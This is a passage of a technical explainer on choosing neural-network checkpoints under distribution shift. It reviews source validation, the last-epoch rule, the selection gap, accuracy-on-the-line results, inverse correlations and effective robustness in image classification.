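# Does the best checkpoint on the source data transfer best under distribution shift?

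## Checkpoints, source validation and transfer

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved copy of a neural network to use after training. An image network computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on a collection of example images. One full pass through the collection is an epoch. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint.

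Many networks are used for tasks other than the one they were trained on. The long initial training run is then called pre-training. The images used in it are the source data, and the images or task the network is later used on are the target data. A difference between the two, such as a new drawing style, new object classes or a new sensor, is a distribution shift.

Suppose a pre-training run has saved sixty checkpoints, and a team wants to use one on photographs from an underwater camera, which look nothing like the source images. The team has a few hundred of these photographs but labels for almost none of them, so it cannot simply score all sixty checkpoints and pick the best. Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Coherence* that further training from different checkpoints of one run can give substantially different results. The pool may also be much larger, since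 a search over learning rates, optimisers and losses easily yields hundreds of checkpoints, as Li, Jia and colleagues (2020) observe in *Ranking Neural Checkpoints*. They also found a few pre-trained networks that did worse on a new task than a network trained from random weights.

### The two default rules

Both of the usual answers ignore the target data. One of them, source validation, grew out of early stopping, which is a remedy for overfitting. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on images it has never seen. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the classic method, which is to split the data into a training set and a smaller validation set, train only on the training set, and measure the validation error every few epochs. The method is to stop when that error is higher than at the previous check and keep the weights from the previous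 check. As Prechelt acknowledges, this assumes that the validation error resembles the error in real use, and a distribution shift puts that assumption in doubt.

Even without a shift, stopping when validation error first rises is too hasty, because real validation curves are jagged. One of Prechelt's had sixteen local minima before serious overfitting began, with an early one at epoch 45 and the best at epoch 205. Practitioners therefore tend to add patience: they stop only after the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, then return to the best checkpoint so far. They can also finish the whole planned run and choose a checkpoint afterwards, which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call post-hoc selection. Their paper, *Don't stop me now*, compares this with patience-based stopping. On its tabular datasets, choosing by the evaluation metric itself worked well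 when the complete run was available, but much less well when the same metric also decided when to stop. Stopping early can also limit transfer. If target accuracy would have peaked at epoch 90 but training ended at epoch 70, the best checkpoint was never created.

Source validation, then, means keeping the checkpoint that scores best on held-out source data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, spell out what it takes for granted, namely that source and target examples follow similar distributions. They cite a theoretical result of Ben-David and colleagues from 2010, which in outline runs

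$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \text{distance between the two distributions}.$$

This is weaker support than it looks, because the inequality cannot rank checkpoints once the distance term is much larger than the differences in their source errors. Suppose two checkpoints have source errors of 21% and 22%, and the distance term is 20 points. Their target errors are then at most 41% and 42%, and either could be lower.

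The other default is to take the last checkpoint. Guiroy and colleagues describe a common habit of training for a number of epochs that worked well in the past and using the final model. This needs no held-out data, so every labelled image can go into training. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication of earlier work on object recognition, compared the last epoch with selection by lowest loss and by best validation score, and chose the last epoch. In that replication, holding out a fifth of the training images lowered mean average precision, a standard score for recognising objects, by 0.7 points.

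### What "best on the source" can mean

Studies of transfer use "best on the source" to mean the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy, the one with the lowest loss on a self-supervised task, or the final one. These can come from three different epochs of the same run.

Accuracy and loss can favor different checkpoints, even in ordinary training with labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, averages $-\ln p$ over the images, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose one checkpoint gets 90 of 100 held-out images right, with $p = 0.8$ on those and $p = 0.2$ on the ten misses. Its average loss is 0.36. A later checkpoint gets 92 right, with $p = 0.95$ on those, but $p = 0.001$ on its eight misses. Its average loss is 0.60, higher than the first checkpoint's because of those eight confident mistakes. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier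 evidence that this happens in real runs, where a few extreme losses raise the average while accuracy holds steady or improves.

Self-supervised learning adds a further complication because it uses no labels, so there is no accuracy to report. The network instead trains on a task built from the images themselves. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns to reconstruct an image after most of its patches have been hidden. The loss on such a task is called the pretext loss, because the task is only a means of learning useful features. A lower pretext loss does not necessarily mean more useful features. Guiroy and colleagues show a masked autoencoder whose validation loss kept falling after its accuracy on satellite images had peaked.

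*LeJEPA* (2025) reports that developers commonly monitor a self-supervised run by its accuracy on a labelled task, because the training loss is often a poor guide. *RankMe* (2022) notes that the settings of most self-supervised methods were chosen using ImageNet's labelled validation set. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, usually in a version with 1,000 classes, and the most common source data in this field.) A self-supervised model may well have been selected using labels before its release. The loss in *LeJEPA* is an exception, with a rank correlation of about 85% between training loss and later accuracy. But that figure comes from comparing runs with different settings, tested on classifying the same dataset they were trained on, so it is little help in choosing among the checkpoints of one run for unfamiliar data.

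The final checkpoint is only presumed to be the best, since it is simply where the budget ran out or someone decided to stop. *DINOv3* (2025), which trained a very large self-supervised image model, kept the learning rate constant instead of fixing the training length in advance, so that training could continue for as long as performance on downstream tasks improved. Its last epoch therefore depends on which downstream tasks were monitored, unlike the last epoch of a fixed schedule.

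### Kinds of target and ways of using a checkpoint

In principle, the mildest change in the target data keeps the same classes but alters the images. For example, a network trained on photographs of dogs and teapots is tested on sketches of them. Direct evaluation runs the network unchanged and counts its correct answers, so it needs target labels only for scoring.

A network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes cannot be evaluated directly on new classes, because it has no output for "ramen" or for a particular species of moss. One has to replace its last layer with a new classifier, which can be trained in two ways. With frozen features, the pre-trained weights stay fixed, and only the new classifier trains, using the list of numbers the network produces for each target image. This is called linear probing when the classifier is linear. With fine-tuning, the new classifier and all the remaining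 pre-trained weights train together on the target data.

Transfer to a new kind of task moves further from the source setting. In segmentation, the network must assign a class to every pixel instead of giving one answer per image. Tasks that need an output for every patch or pixel are called dense tasks. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either of them covers, then averages the results over classes. Dense tasks depend on what the network has kept about each small region, which image-level accuracy may not reflect at all. In *DINOv3*, ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, while segmentation got worse after a fairly early point.

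How a checkpoint is used affects how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. Direct evaluation tests the whole network, including the final classifier, which is fitted closely to the source images. Evaluating frozen features tests only the body of the network. Guiroy and colleagues train only a new last layer for this reason, accepting lower scores for a cleaner comparison between checkpoints. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, often a great deal, so it may make up for some of the weaknesses of a badly chosen checkpoint. Li and colleagues found cases where the fully converged source network was not the best one to fine-tune. They also found that a linear classifier's accuracy on a network's frozen features is a strong indicator of the network's accuracy after fine-tuning. Still, a large difference between checkpoints under frozen features does not prove a large difference after fine-tuning,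 so a reader has to check which of the two a study measured.

Fine-tuning produces its own series of checkpoints, separate from those saved during pre-training. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) gives the standard procedure for training on a new dataset, which is to hold out 20% of its training images and report the test accuracy of the checkpoint that does best on them. Validation is reliable here because the held-out images come from the same data as the test images. Problems arise earlier, when someone uses scores on the source data to choose which pre-trained checkpoint to fine-tune.

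### The selection gap

To say how much a rule costs, number the checkpoints $1, \dots, E$ and write $S_e$ for the source validation score of checkpoint $e$ and $T_e$ for its score on the target test set. Source validation picks

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} S_e .$$

The oracle checkpoint is the one with the highest $T_e$. Finding it takes the labelled target test set, so it is known only in hindsight and serves as a yardstick. The selection gap is

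$$G = \max_{e} T_e - T_{\hat{e}} .$$

For the last-epoch rule, $E$ replaces $\hat{e}$. The gap is zero when the rule selects the oracle checkpoint, and it cannot be negative if both scores come from the same test set.

An invented run with five checkpoints shows how this works.

| Epoch | Source validation accuracy (%) | Target test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.1 | 33.0 |
| 40 | 75.4 | 37.2 |
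| 60 | 78.0 | 38.5 |
| 80 | 79.6 | 36.9 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 36.1 |

Source validation picks epoch 80, which scores 36.9% on the target, 1.6 points below the oracle checkpoint at epoch 60 (38.5%). The last epoch is 2.4 points below the oracle. Source and target accuracy have a correlation of 0.76 across the five checkpoints, mostly because both are poor at epoch 20, so a fairly high correlation over a whole run doesn't guarantee that source validation picks the best target checkpoint. Stopping at epoch 20 to avoid overtraining would give a score 5.5 points below the oracle, a far larger gap than under either default rule.

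Some researchers, including Apicella and colleagues, divide the gap by the oracle score, which turns the 1.6 points into 4.2%. The division matters when scores are low, because a two-point loss is minor at 75% accuracy but serious at 15%.

The measured gap is slightly too large on average. A test set is a finite sample, so each $T_e$ is the checkpoint's true accuracy plus some sampling error, and the error is likely to be positive for the checkpoint with the highest measured score. This is called the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several noisy scores is at least as large as the maximum of their true values. The score of the rule's pick has no such bias, because the rule doesn't use the target test set, so the bias in the highest score carries over to the gap.

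The best checkpoint's score overstates its accuracy by an amount that depends on the noise and the number of competing checkpoints. If $N$ checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the excess is the standard error of one score times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, a formula that *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives for winners in general. On 10,000 test images with accuracy near 38%, the standard error is about 0.49 points, so the excess would be 0.56 points with five equally good checkpoints and 1.1 with fifty. Real checkpoints from one run share the test images and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the excess. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the excess for fifty falls to about half a point. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is worst when there are many close competitors,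 so the excess is also smaller when one checkpoint is plainly ahead. On a test set of this size, a gap of three points is therefore mostly real, while a gap of 0.3 points may be noise.

Choosing the oracle checkpoint on one part of the target data and scoring it on another avoids the bias of selecting and scoring on the same data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a small part for selection and a large part for the final score. They also let their oracle evaluate on the target only a few times, and only at the end of each training run, so it picks among training settings and never among epochs. Guiroy and colleagues instead evaluate every saved checkpoint on the full target test set and take the best, which is the usual practice for single runs but is subject to the bias. Using several target datasets also helps. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends this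 because one lucky choice can fit a single test set much more easily than it can fit many.

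## Source accuracy as a predictor across separately trained models

The best evidence for source validation comes from comparisons of many separately trained models, which often rank almost the same on the target data as on the source data.

### Sixteen ImageNet networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 network designs on ImageNet, with accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, and transferred each to 12 other classification datasets. They tested each design with frozen features and with fine-tuning and, as a control, trained it from random weights on the target data alone. The target datasets covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and scenes, and the smallest had 2,040 training images.

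Going from 50% to 51% accuracy raises the odds of a correct answer by about 4%, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, so they converted every accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They averaged each network's log odds over the 12 targets and correlated the averages with the ImageNet log odds. The correlation $r$ (1 for points exactly on a rising straight line, 0 for no linear relation) was 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning. It was only 0.55 for networks trained from scratch, so the link depends a good deal on the ImageNet weights, not just the network design.

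Kornblith and colleagues found the 0.99 correlation after retraining all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used publicly available checkpoints instead, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four choices in the usual training recipe for one family of networks, including dropout (switching off random units during training) and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels). These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they changed the average transfer accuracy of frozen features by about as much as the gap between the worst and best networks trained with good settings. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect.

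Late checkpoints of a single run also tend to differ by less than a percentage point in accuracy on the source data. They share a training recipe, which is a reason to trust source validation more when choosing among them, but the result shows that a small lead on ImageNet can be a poor predictor of how well frozen features transfer.

### A straight line after a change of scale

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used far more models and a different kind of target. Their target data keep the source classes, so they could evaluate each model directly. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to convolutional networks and transformers, and plotted each one's target accuracy $T$ against its source accuracy $S$. On many shifts the points fell along a line, provided that both axes used the probit scale:

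$$\Phi^{-1}(T) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(S) + b .$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse stretches the ends of the accuracy scale much as log odds do. With a slope $a$ of 0.7 and an offset $b$ of 0, a model with 90% source accuracy should score about 81.5% on the target, and one with 95% should score about 87.5%. Every model loses accuracy under the shift, but their order stays the same.

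The table gives some of the fits. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for. For a straight-line fit it equals $r^2$.

| Source data | Target data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from other sources | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
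| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animals in camera traps | New camera traps, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also evaluated networks after every epoch of training on CIFAR-10. The checkpoints from all epochs fell on the same line as the finished models, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2. The result was the same on four other shifts, including CINIC-10 and the satellite images. Longer training, different settings and more training images moved a model along the line, not off it. If that held exactly, source validation would have no selection gap, because on a rising line the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy also has the highest accuracy under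 shift. Miller and colleagues draw this conclusion for model selection, but only for shifts that have such a line.

Under some shifts, source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of artificial corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images. For several of them, source and target accuracy were only loosely related, and plain Gaussian noise was one of the worst. The clearest failure was Camelyon17, where models classify patches of breast tissue by whether they contain tumour, and the target patches come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance with two classes, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pre-training on ImageNet did not reduce it.

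### Why there should be a line, and what breaks it

The theoretical bound from Ben-David and colleagues allows target accuracy to vary widely at a given source accuracy, so it cannot explain a tight line. Miller and colleagues offer a small model that can. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, drawn from a round Gaussian cloud with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

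$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed numbers and $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. On source data $\theta\cdot x$ has mean $y\,\theta\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so

$$\Phi^{-1}(S) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

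Putting in the shifted centre and spread gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(T) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(S) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second depends on the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. When the weights and the shift direction are independent, that cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is small for data with many dimensions, so all the classifiers lie close to one line, however they were trained.

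The linear relationship fails when $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are not independent. An adversary who knows the models can choose a shift that hurts some of them far more than others. Pre-training on other data can also give the weights information about the shift, which may put a model above the line. This may explain the camera-trap results, where models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied photographs may help a network handle unfamiliar viewpoints.

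A change in the shape of the noise also breaks the linear trend. Suppose the clouds are stretched, with covariance $\Sigma$, so that source accuracy depends on $\theta\cdot\mu\,/\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}$. Adding round noise of variance $s^2$ to the images changes the denominator to $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta + s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$. Two classifiers with equal source accuracy can differ in how large $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is relative to $\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta$, and the noise then reduces the accuracy of one more than the other. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.44 with round Gaussian noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. These results fit the model, but it describes linear classifiers on Gaussian data and does not specifically explain Camelyon17.

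### Inverse correlations

When source and target accuracy are only weakly correlated across models, source accuracy is little help in predicting which model will transfer best. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. This is worse for source validation, because choosing the model with the highest source accuracy then favors models that transfer poorly.

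Their main experiment uses Camelyon17. They took ten versions of one network, which the dataset's creators had pre-trained from different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, with ten seeds, giving 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every group that shared a pre-trained network, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose across the different numbers of epochs. The differences in source accuracy were very small, so the team also trained classifiers with an extra loss term that pushes them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of source accuracy. Their target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a peak, then fell as source accuracy kept rising.

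They then trained standard networks by ordinary methods on five more datasets, recording every epoch for ten seeds, and found inverse correlations of varying strength on four. Two of these were Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and a text dataset whose target documents come from later years. On both, the source and target scores peaked at different epochs, with a clear trade-off between them. Teney and colleagues conclude that source validation is a poor guide to early stopping on such data.

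They explain the effect with a linear example. Some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while others, which they call spurious, predict the label well only in the source data. Their theorem says that adding a spurious feature to a model can lower its source error and raise its target error. Suppose a quantity $y$ equals a stable feature plus noise of variance 0.5. A model that uses only the stable feature has a mean squared error of 0.5 on source and target alike. Now add a spurious feature equal to $y$ plus noise, with a noise variance of 0.5 in the source data and 4 in the target data. The best source predictor gives each feature a weight of one half, and its source error drops to 0.25. With the same weights, its target error is

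$$0.25\times 0.5 + 0.25\times 4 = 1.125,$$

more than double what it was. If a network picks up such a feature late in training, source validation will favour the later and worse checkpoint.

Teney and colleagues attribute the absence of this pattern in earlier studies to how those studies chose their models. Wenzel and colleagues had reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a large study of fine-tuned networks. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers from their own experiment that had trained for the full ten epochs and pooled all ten pre-trained networks in one plot, the falling patterns disappeared, and they got the same vertical stripe that Wenzel and colleagues had seen on Camelyon17. Studies that keep only the models with the best source accuracy have a similar problem, since they discard the models that could have shown a trade-off.

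This criticism fits Miller and colleagues less well, since they evaluated every epoch on five shifts and themselves presented Camelyon17 as an exception. They also state that not all shifts have a linear trend. Teney and colleagues say that they cannot estimate how common inverse correlations are, and their most striking plots come from retraining a single layer. The two sets of results are compatible if the shifts are of different kinds. In re-collected test sets, mostly the same features remain useful, whereas Waterbirds was built around a feature that stops being useful.

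### Whether the benchmarks produce the line

In the usual example of a spurious feature, cows in the training images stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model may label any animal on grass a cow (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*). Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still had a line, so they conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features. They recommend looking for natural upheavals in the data, such as a pandemic.

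This argument concerns only what the benchmarks can test, so the line still holds for re-collected test sets and new satellite images. Someone whose target differs from the source in those mild ways can rely on it. But many benchmarks with a good fit are weak evidence about a target where a shortcut fails.

Even if target accuracy rises with source accuracy across a whole dataset, it may fall as source accuracy rises on some of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such images with a method called OODSelect. They trained up to 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which target images each one classified correctly. An optimiser then searched for a fixed-size subset of target images on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy. They measured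 the result on models not used in the search, to guard against a chance result.

On Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs, the correlation between models' source and target accuracy was 0.89 across all target images but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. On the chest X-ray data, it was 0.86 across all target images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, more than three quarters of them. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest that includes the heart). On PACS, which tests networks on sketches, the subset with a negative correlation was only about 6% of the images. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so difficulty alone does not explain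 the negative correlations.

A search that can choose its images will find unfavourable ones. It also needs target labels and a great many models, so nobody could use it to choose a checkpoint for a new target. Still, a subset covering three quarters of the data is too large to ignore, and the model with the best source score would be a poor choice for a clinic whose patients resemble that subset. The study also addresses the concern that the correlation comes from biased sampling of models. With thousands of models that varied in design, pre-training and settings, the correlation on the full target sets was still positive, so narrow sampling cannot be the whole reason for it.

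The term "accuracy on the line" covers correlations of very different strengths. A correlation of 0.89 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.79, far below the values of 0.98 and above that Miller and colleagues found, and the OODSelect study applies the term to any correlation above 0.3.

Other recent results are similarly mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on shifts that gradually increase in strength, again found that source and target accuracy were correlated. Larger models did better under these shifts, but in one family the advantage disappeared after adjusting for source accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers a change in the link between an example's label and its origin. Across five training runs, accuracy on the worst-performing group in the source data did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy in the target data. Five runs are few, and worst-group accuracy is noisier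 than overall accuracy, so the result is suggestive at best. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods for predicting a model's target accuracy. These methods also failed on groups with strong spurious correlations, but worked much better on groups without them.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Once a line exists, a model's distance above it is informative in its own right. This distance is the model's effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020. If $\beta(S)$ is the target accuracy that the line predicts from source accuracy $S$, then

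$$\rho = T - \beta(S).$$

If the line predicts 68% target accuracy for a model with 80% source accuracy, and the model scores 71% on the target, its effective robustness is 3 points. Taori and colleagues examined 204 ImageNet models and found that only a handful had any effective robustness, most of them pre-trained on much larger datasets.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) measured source accuracy, target accuracy and $\rho$ after each epoch of fine-tuning. Some networks were pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and others were pre-trained on larger datasets and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The source data are the images used for fine-tuning. The target for CIFAR-10 was CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set like CIFAR-10.2, and the targets for ImageNet were ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

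In the pre-trained networks, effective robustness peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then shrank, usually to nothing by the end. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Larger, more varied and harder pre-training data gave a higher peak. At their peak, the pre-trained networks correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong. The team tried several ways of keeping effective robustness high at high source accuracy, and none worked.

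Target accuracy can keep rising after $\rho$ peaks, so the peak is not in itself a reason to stop training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that at epoch 2 a network scores 70% on the source and 61% on the target, where the line predicts 57%, so $\rho$ is 4 points. At epoch 10 it scores 80% on the source and 68.5% on the target, where the line predicts 68%, so $\rho$ is 0.5 points. The network has lost nearly all its effective robustness, but its target accuracy is 7.5 points higher. Andreassen and colleagues found that source and target accuracy both rose while effective robustness declined. In such runs, choosing a checkpoint by source validation accuracy works well for the target.

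The decline suggests that fine-tuning loses something useful, and later work recovered some of it without going back to an earlier epoch. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of a network before and after fine-tuning. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), standard fine-tuning gave 86.2% on ImageNet and an average of 68.6% over five shifted test sets, while the averaged network scored 87.1% and 77.4%. Averaging therefore gained 8.8 points under shift and 0.9 points on the source, so the best available model is not always a checkpoint from the run.

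Target accuracy can also fall during fine-tuning. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks for ten epochs on one variant of ImageNet, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the other variants. They measured relative robustness, the accuracy after fine-tuning minus the accuracy before it, averaged over the test sets and then over the choice of fine-tuning set. A vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet with strong augmentation gained 1.3 points on average. The same design lost about 38 points when pre-trained on much larger collections of images paired with text (LAION-2B or the data OpenAI used for CLIP). Linear probing limited those losses to 2 points.

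The results probably differ from those of Andreassen and colleagues because a set of sketches is much narrower than ImageNet as fine-tuning data. The benchmark also used one learning rate for every network, which may matter because a rate that suits one kind of pre-trained network can severely degrade another. Its scores compare only the start and end of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether target accuracy rose before it fell.

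Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, examined intermediate checkpoints. They fine-tuned CLIP-type networks, which match images to text, on 200 bird species, and for each run they selected the checkpoint that best matched bird photographs to species names. They also measured how well each checkpoint matched photographs of birds from categories absent from the fine-tuning data to descriptions of the birds' features without their names. In the clearest case, this second score peaked near epoch 20, but the selected checkpoint came from epoch 60. When they trained on names alone, the second score rose above its starting value for a time, but almost all of that gain had disappeared by the selected epoch.

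In other runs the peak came before, at or after the selected checkpoint. The researchers also located each peak in hindsight, so the winner's curse somewhat exaggerates the losses. The target differed from the selection rule in two ways, with new birds and a different kind of question about them, so it is a harder test than the re-collected images of *Accuracy on the Line*.

### Range and rank

Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.99 across the epochs of training. This supports source validation less directly than it appears to, because the weak early checkpoints can account for most of the fit whatever happens in the last few epochs, as in the earlier example with five checkpoints.

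The reason is in the definition of $R^2$, which compares the scatter around the line with the total spread of the target scores:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the scatter}}{\text{total variance of the target scores}} .$$

Suppose target scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1 point. Across models whose target scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, $R^2$ is $1 - 1/225$, or 0.996. Across the last few checkpoints of a run, whose predicted scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the total variance is $0.09 + 1 = 1.09$ and $R^2$ is $0.09/1.09$, or 0.08. The relation is the same in both cases, but $R^2$ is lower for the checkpoints because their scores cover a narrower range.

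The invented scores below include five separately trained models, A to E, and four late checkpoints of a sixth, F.

| Model | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| B | 56.0 | 39.5 |
| C | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| D | 68.0 | 49.1 |
| E | 74.0 | 54.5 |
| F, epoch 70 | 79.0 | 58.8 |
| F, epoch 80 | 79.2 | 58.7 |
| F, epoch 90 | 79.4 | 58.3 |
| F, epoch 100 | 79.6 | 58.1 |

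The correlation is 0.999 across all nine rows but −0.98 among the four checkpoints of F, where source validation picks the worst one. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is less sensitive to range, but it can also be high when source validation picks the wrong checkpoint. It is 0.83 over the nine rows because most pairs of rows are far apart and in the right order.

The mistake costs only 0.7 points, though, and this is no accident of the numbers. Suppose the line rises and every checkpoint's target accuracy lies within $\varepsilon$ points of it. The oracle checkpoint scores at most $\varepsilon$ above the line's prediction for it. That prediction is no higher than the prediction for the checkpoint that source validation picks, because the pick has the higher source accuracy. The pick, in turn, scores at most $\varepsilon$ below its own prediction. Therefore

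$$G \le 2\varepsilon ,$$

where $G$ is the selection gap. In the table every row lies within 0.6 points of the line $T = 0.8\,S - 5$, so the gap could not have exceeded 1.2 points.

The width of the scatter around the line, in points, limits how much target accuracy is lost by choosing a checkpoint on source validation. Neither $r$ nor $R^2$ gives this width directly. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training keeps models within 1 point of the line on shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. If they are right, choosing by source validation loses at most 2 points on those targets. On Camelyon17, where models with equal source accuracy differ by up to 45 points on the target, the same reasoning gives no useful limit. Even a 2-point loss can be most of the gain available from choosing carefully among good checkpoints.

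Checkpoints of one run do not scatter as independent models do. If all the late checkpoints of F were half a point above the line, their order would be unaffected. The order changes only if the distance from the line changes during training. Between two neighbouring epochs,

$$T_{e+1} - T_e = \big[\beta(S_{e+1}) - \beta(S_e)\big] + \big[\rho_{e+1} - \rho_e\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain that the line predicts from better source accuracy, and the second is the change in effective robustness. In the fine-tuning runs of Andreassen and colleagues, the second bracket was negative late in training, but the first was larger, so target accuracy kept rising. Near the end of a long run, source accuracy barely changes and the first bracket shrinks towards zero. It can shrink sooner if the line flattens at high source accuracy, as a study of 4,800 image models suggests it may. Once the first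 bracket is close to zero, any further loss of effective robustness lowers target accuracy, and detecting this requires scores from successive checkpoints of the same run.

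## A study of 4,800 image models

Source accuracy also becomes a poor guide if target accuracy levels off while source accuracy is still rising. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 4,800 models, with between ten million and ten billion weights, and found this levelling off on most of the target tasks it examined.

### The pool of models

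The pool has 2,974 vision transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information across them. An MLP-Mixer also combines information across patches, but in the same way for every image. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. All of the models were trained on labelled images, either from JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million images in about 18,000 classes, or ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in 21,000 classes.

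The 25 target tasks included classifying pets, cars, textures, satellite images and slides of tumour tissue, and counting objects in computer-generated scenes. Most tests used frozen features and 1 to 25 labelled target images per class (the number of "shots"). The team chose this setting because pre-training matters most when target labels are scarce. They also fine-tuned a smaller set of networks on 1,000 images per task, and target accuracy levelled off in those tests too.

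The team collected most of these models from other researchers, who had trained them for their own purposes, so nobody designed them to show a levelling off. But the pool reflects what those researchers cared about, which was usually a high score on ImageNet.

### The upper hull

When each model is plotted as a point, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis, the points form a wide cloud. A curve fitted through the middle of the cloud depends on where the points are crowded. Hundreds of models with mediocre target accuracy at one source accuracy would pull the curve down. Abnar and colleagues therefore also fitted curves to the upper hull, the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the cloud.

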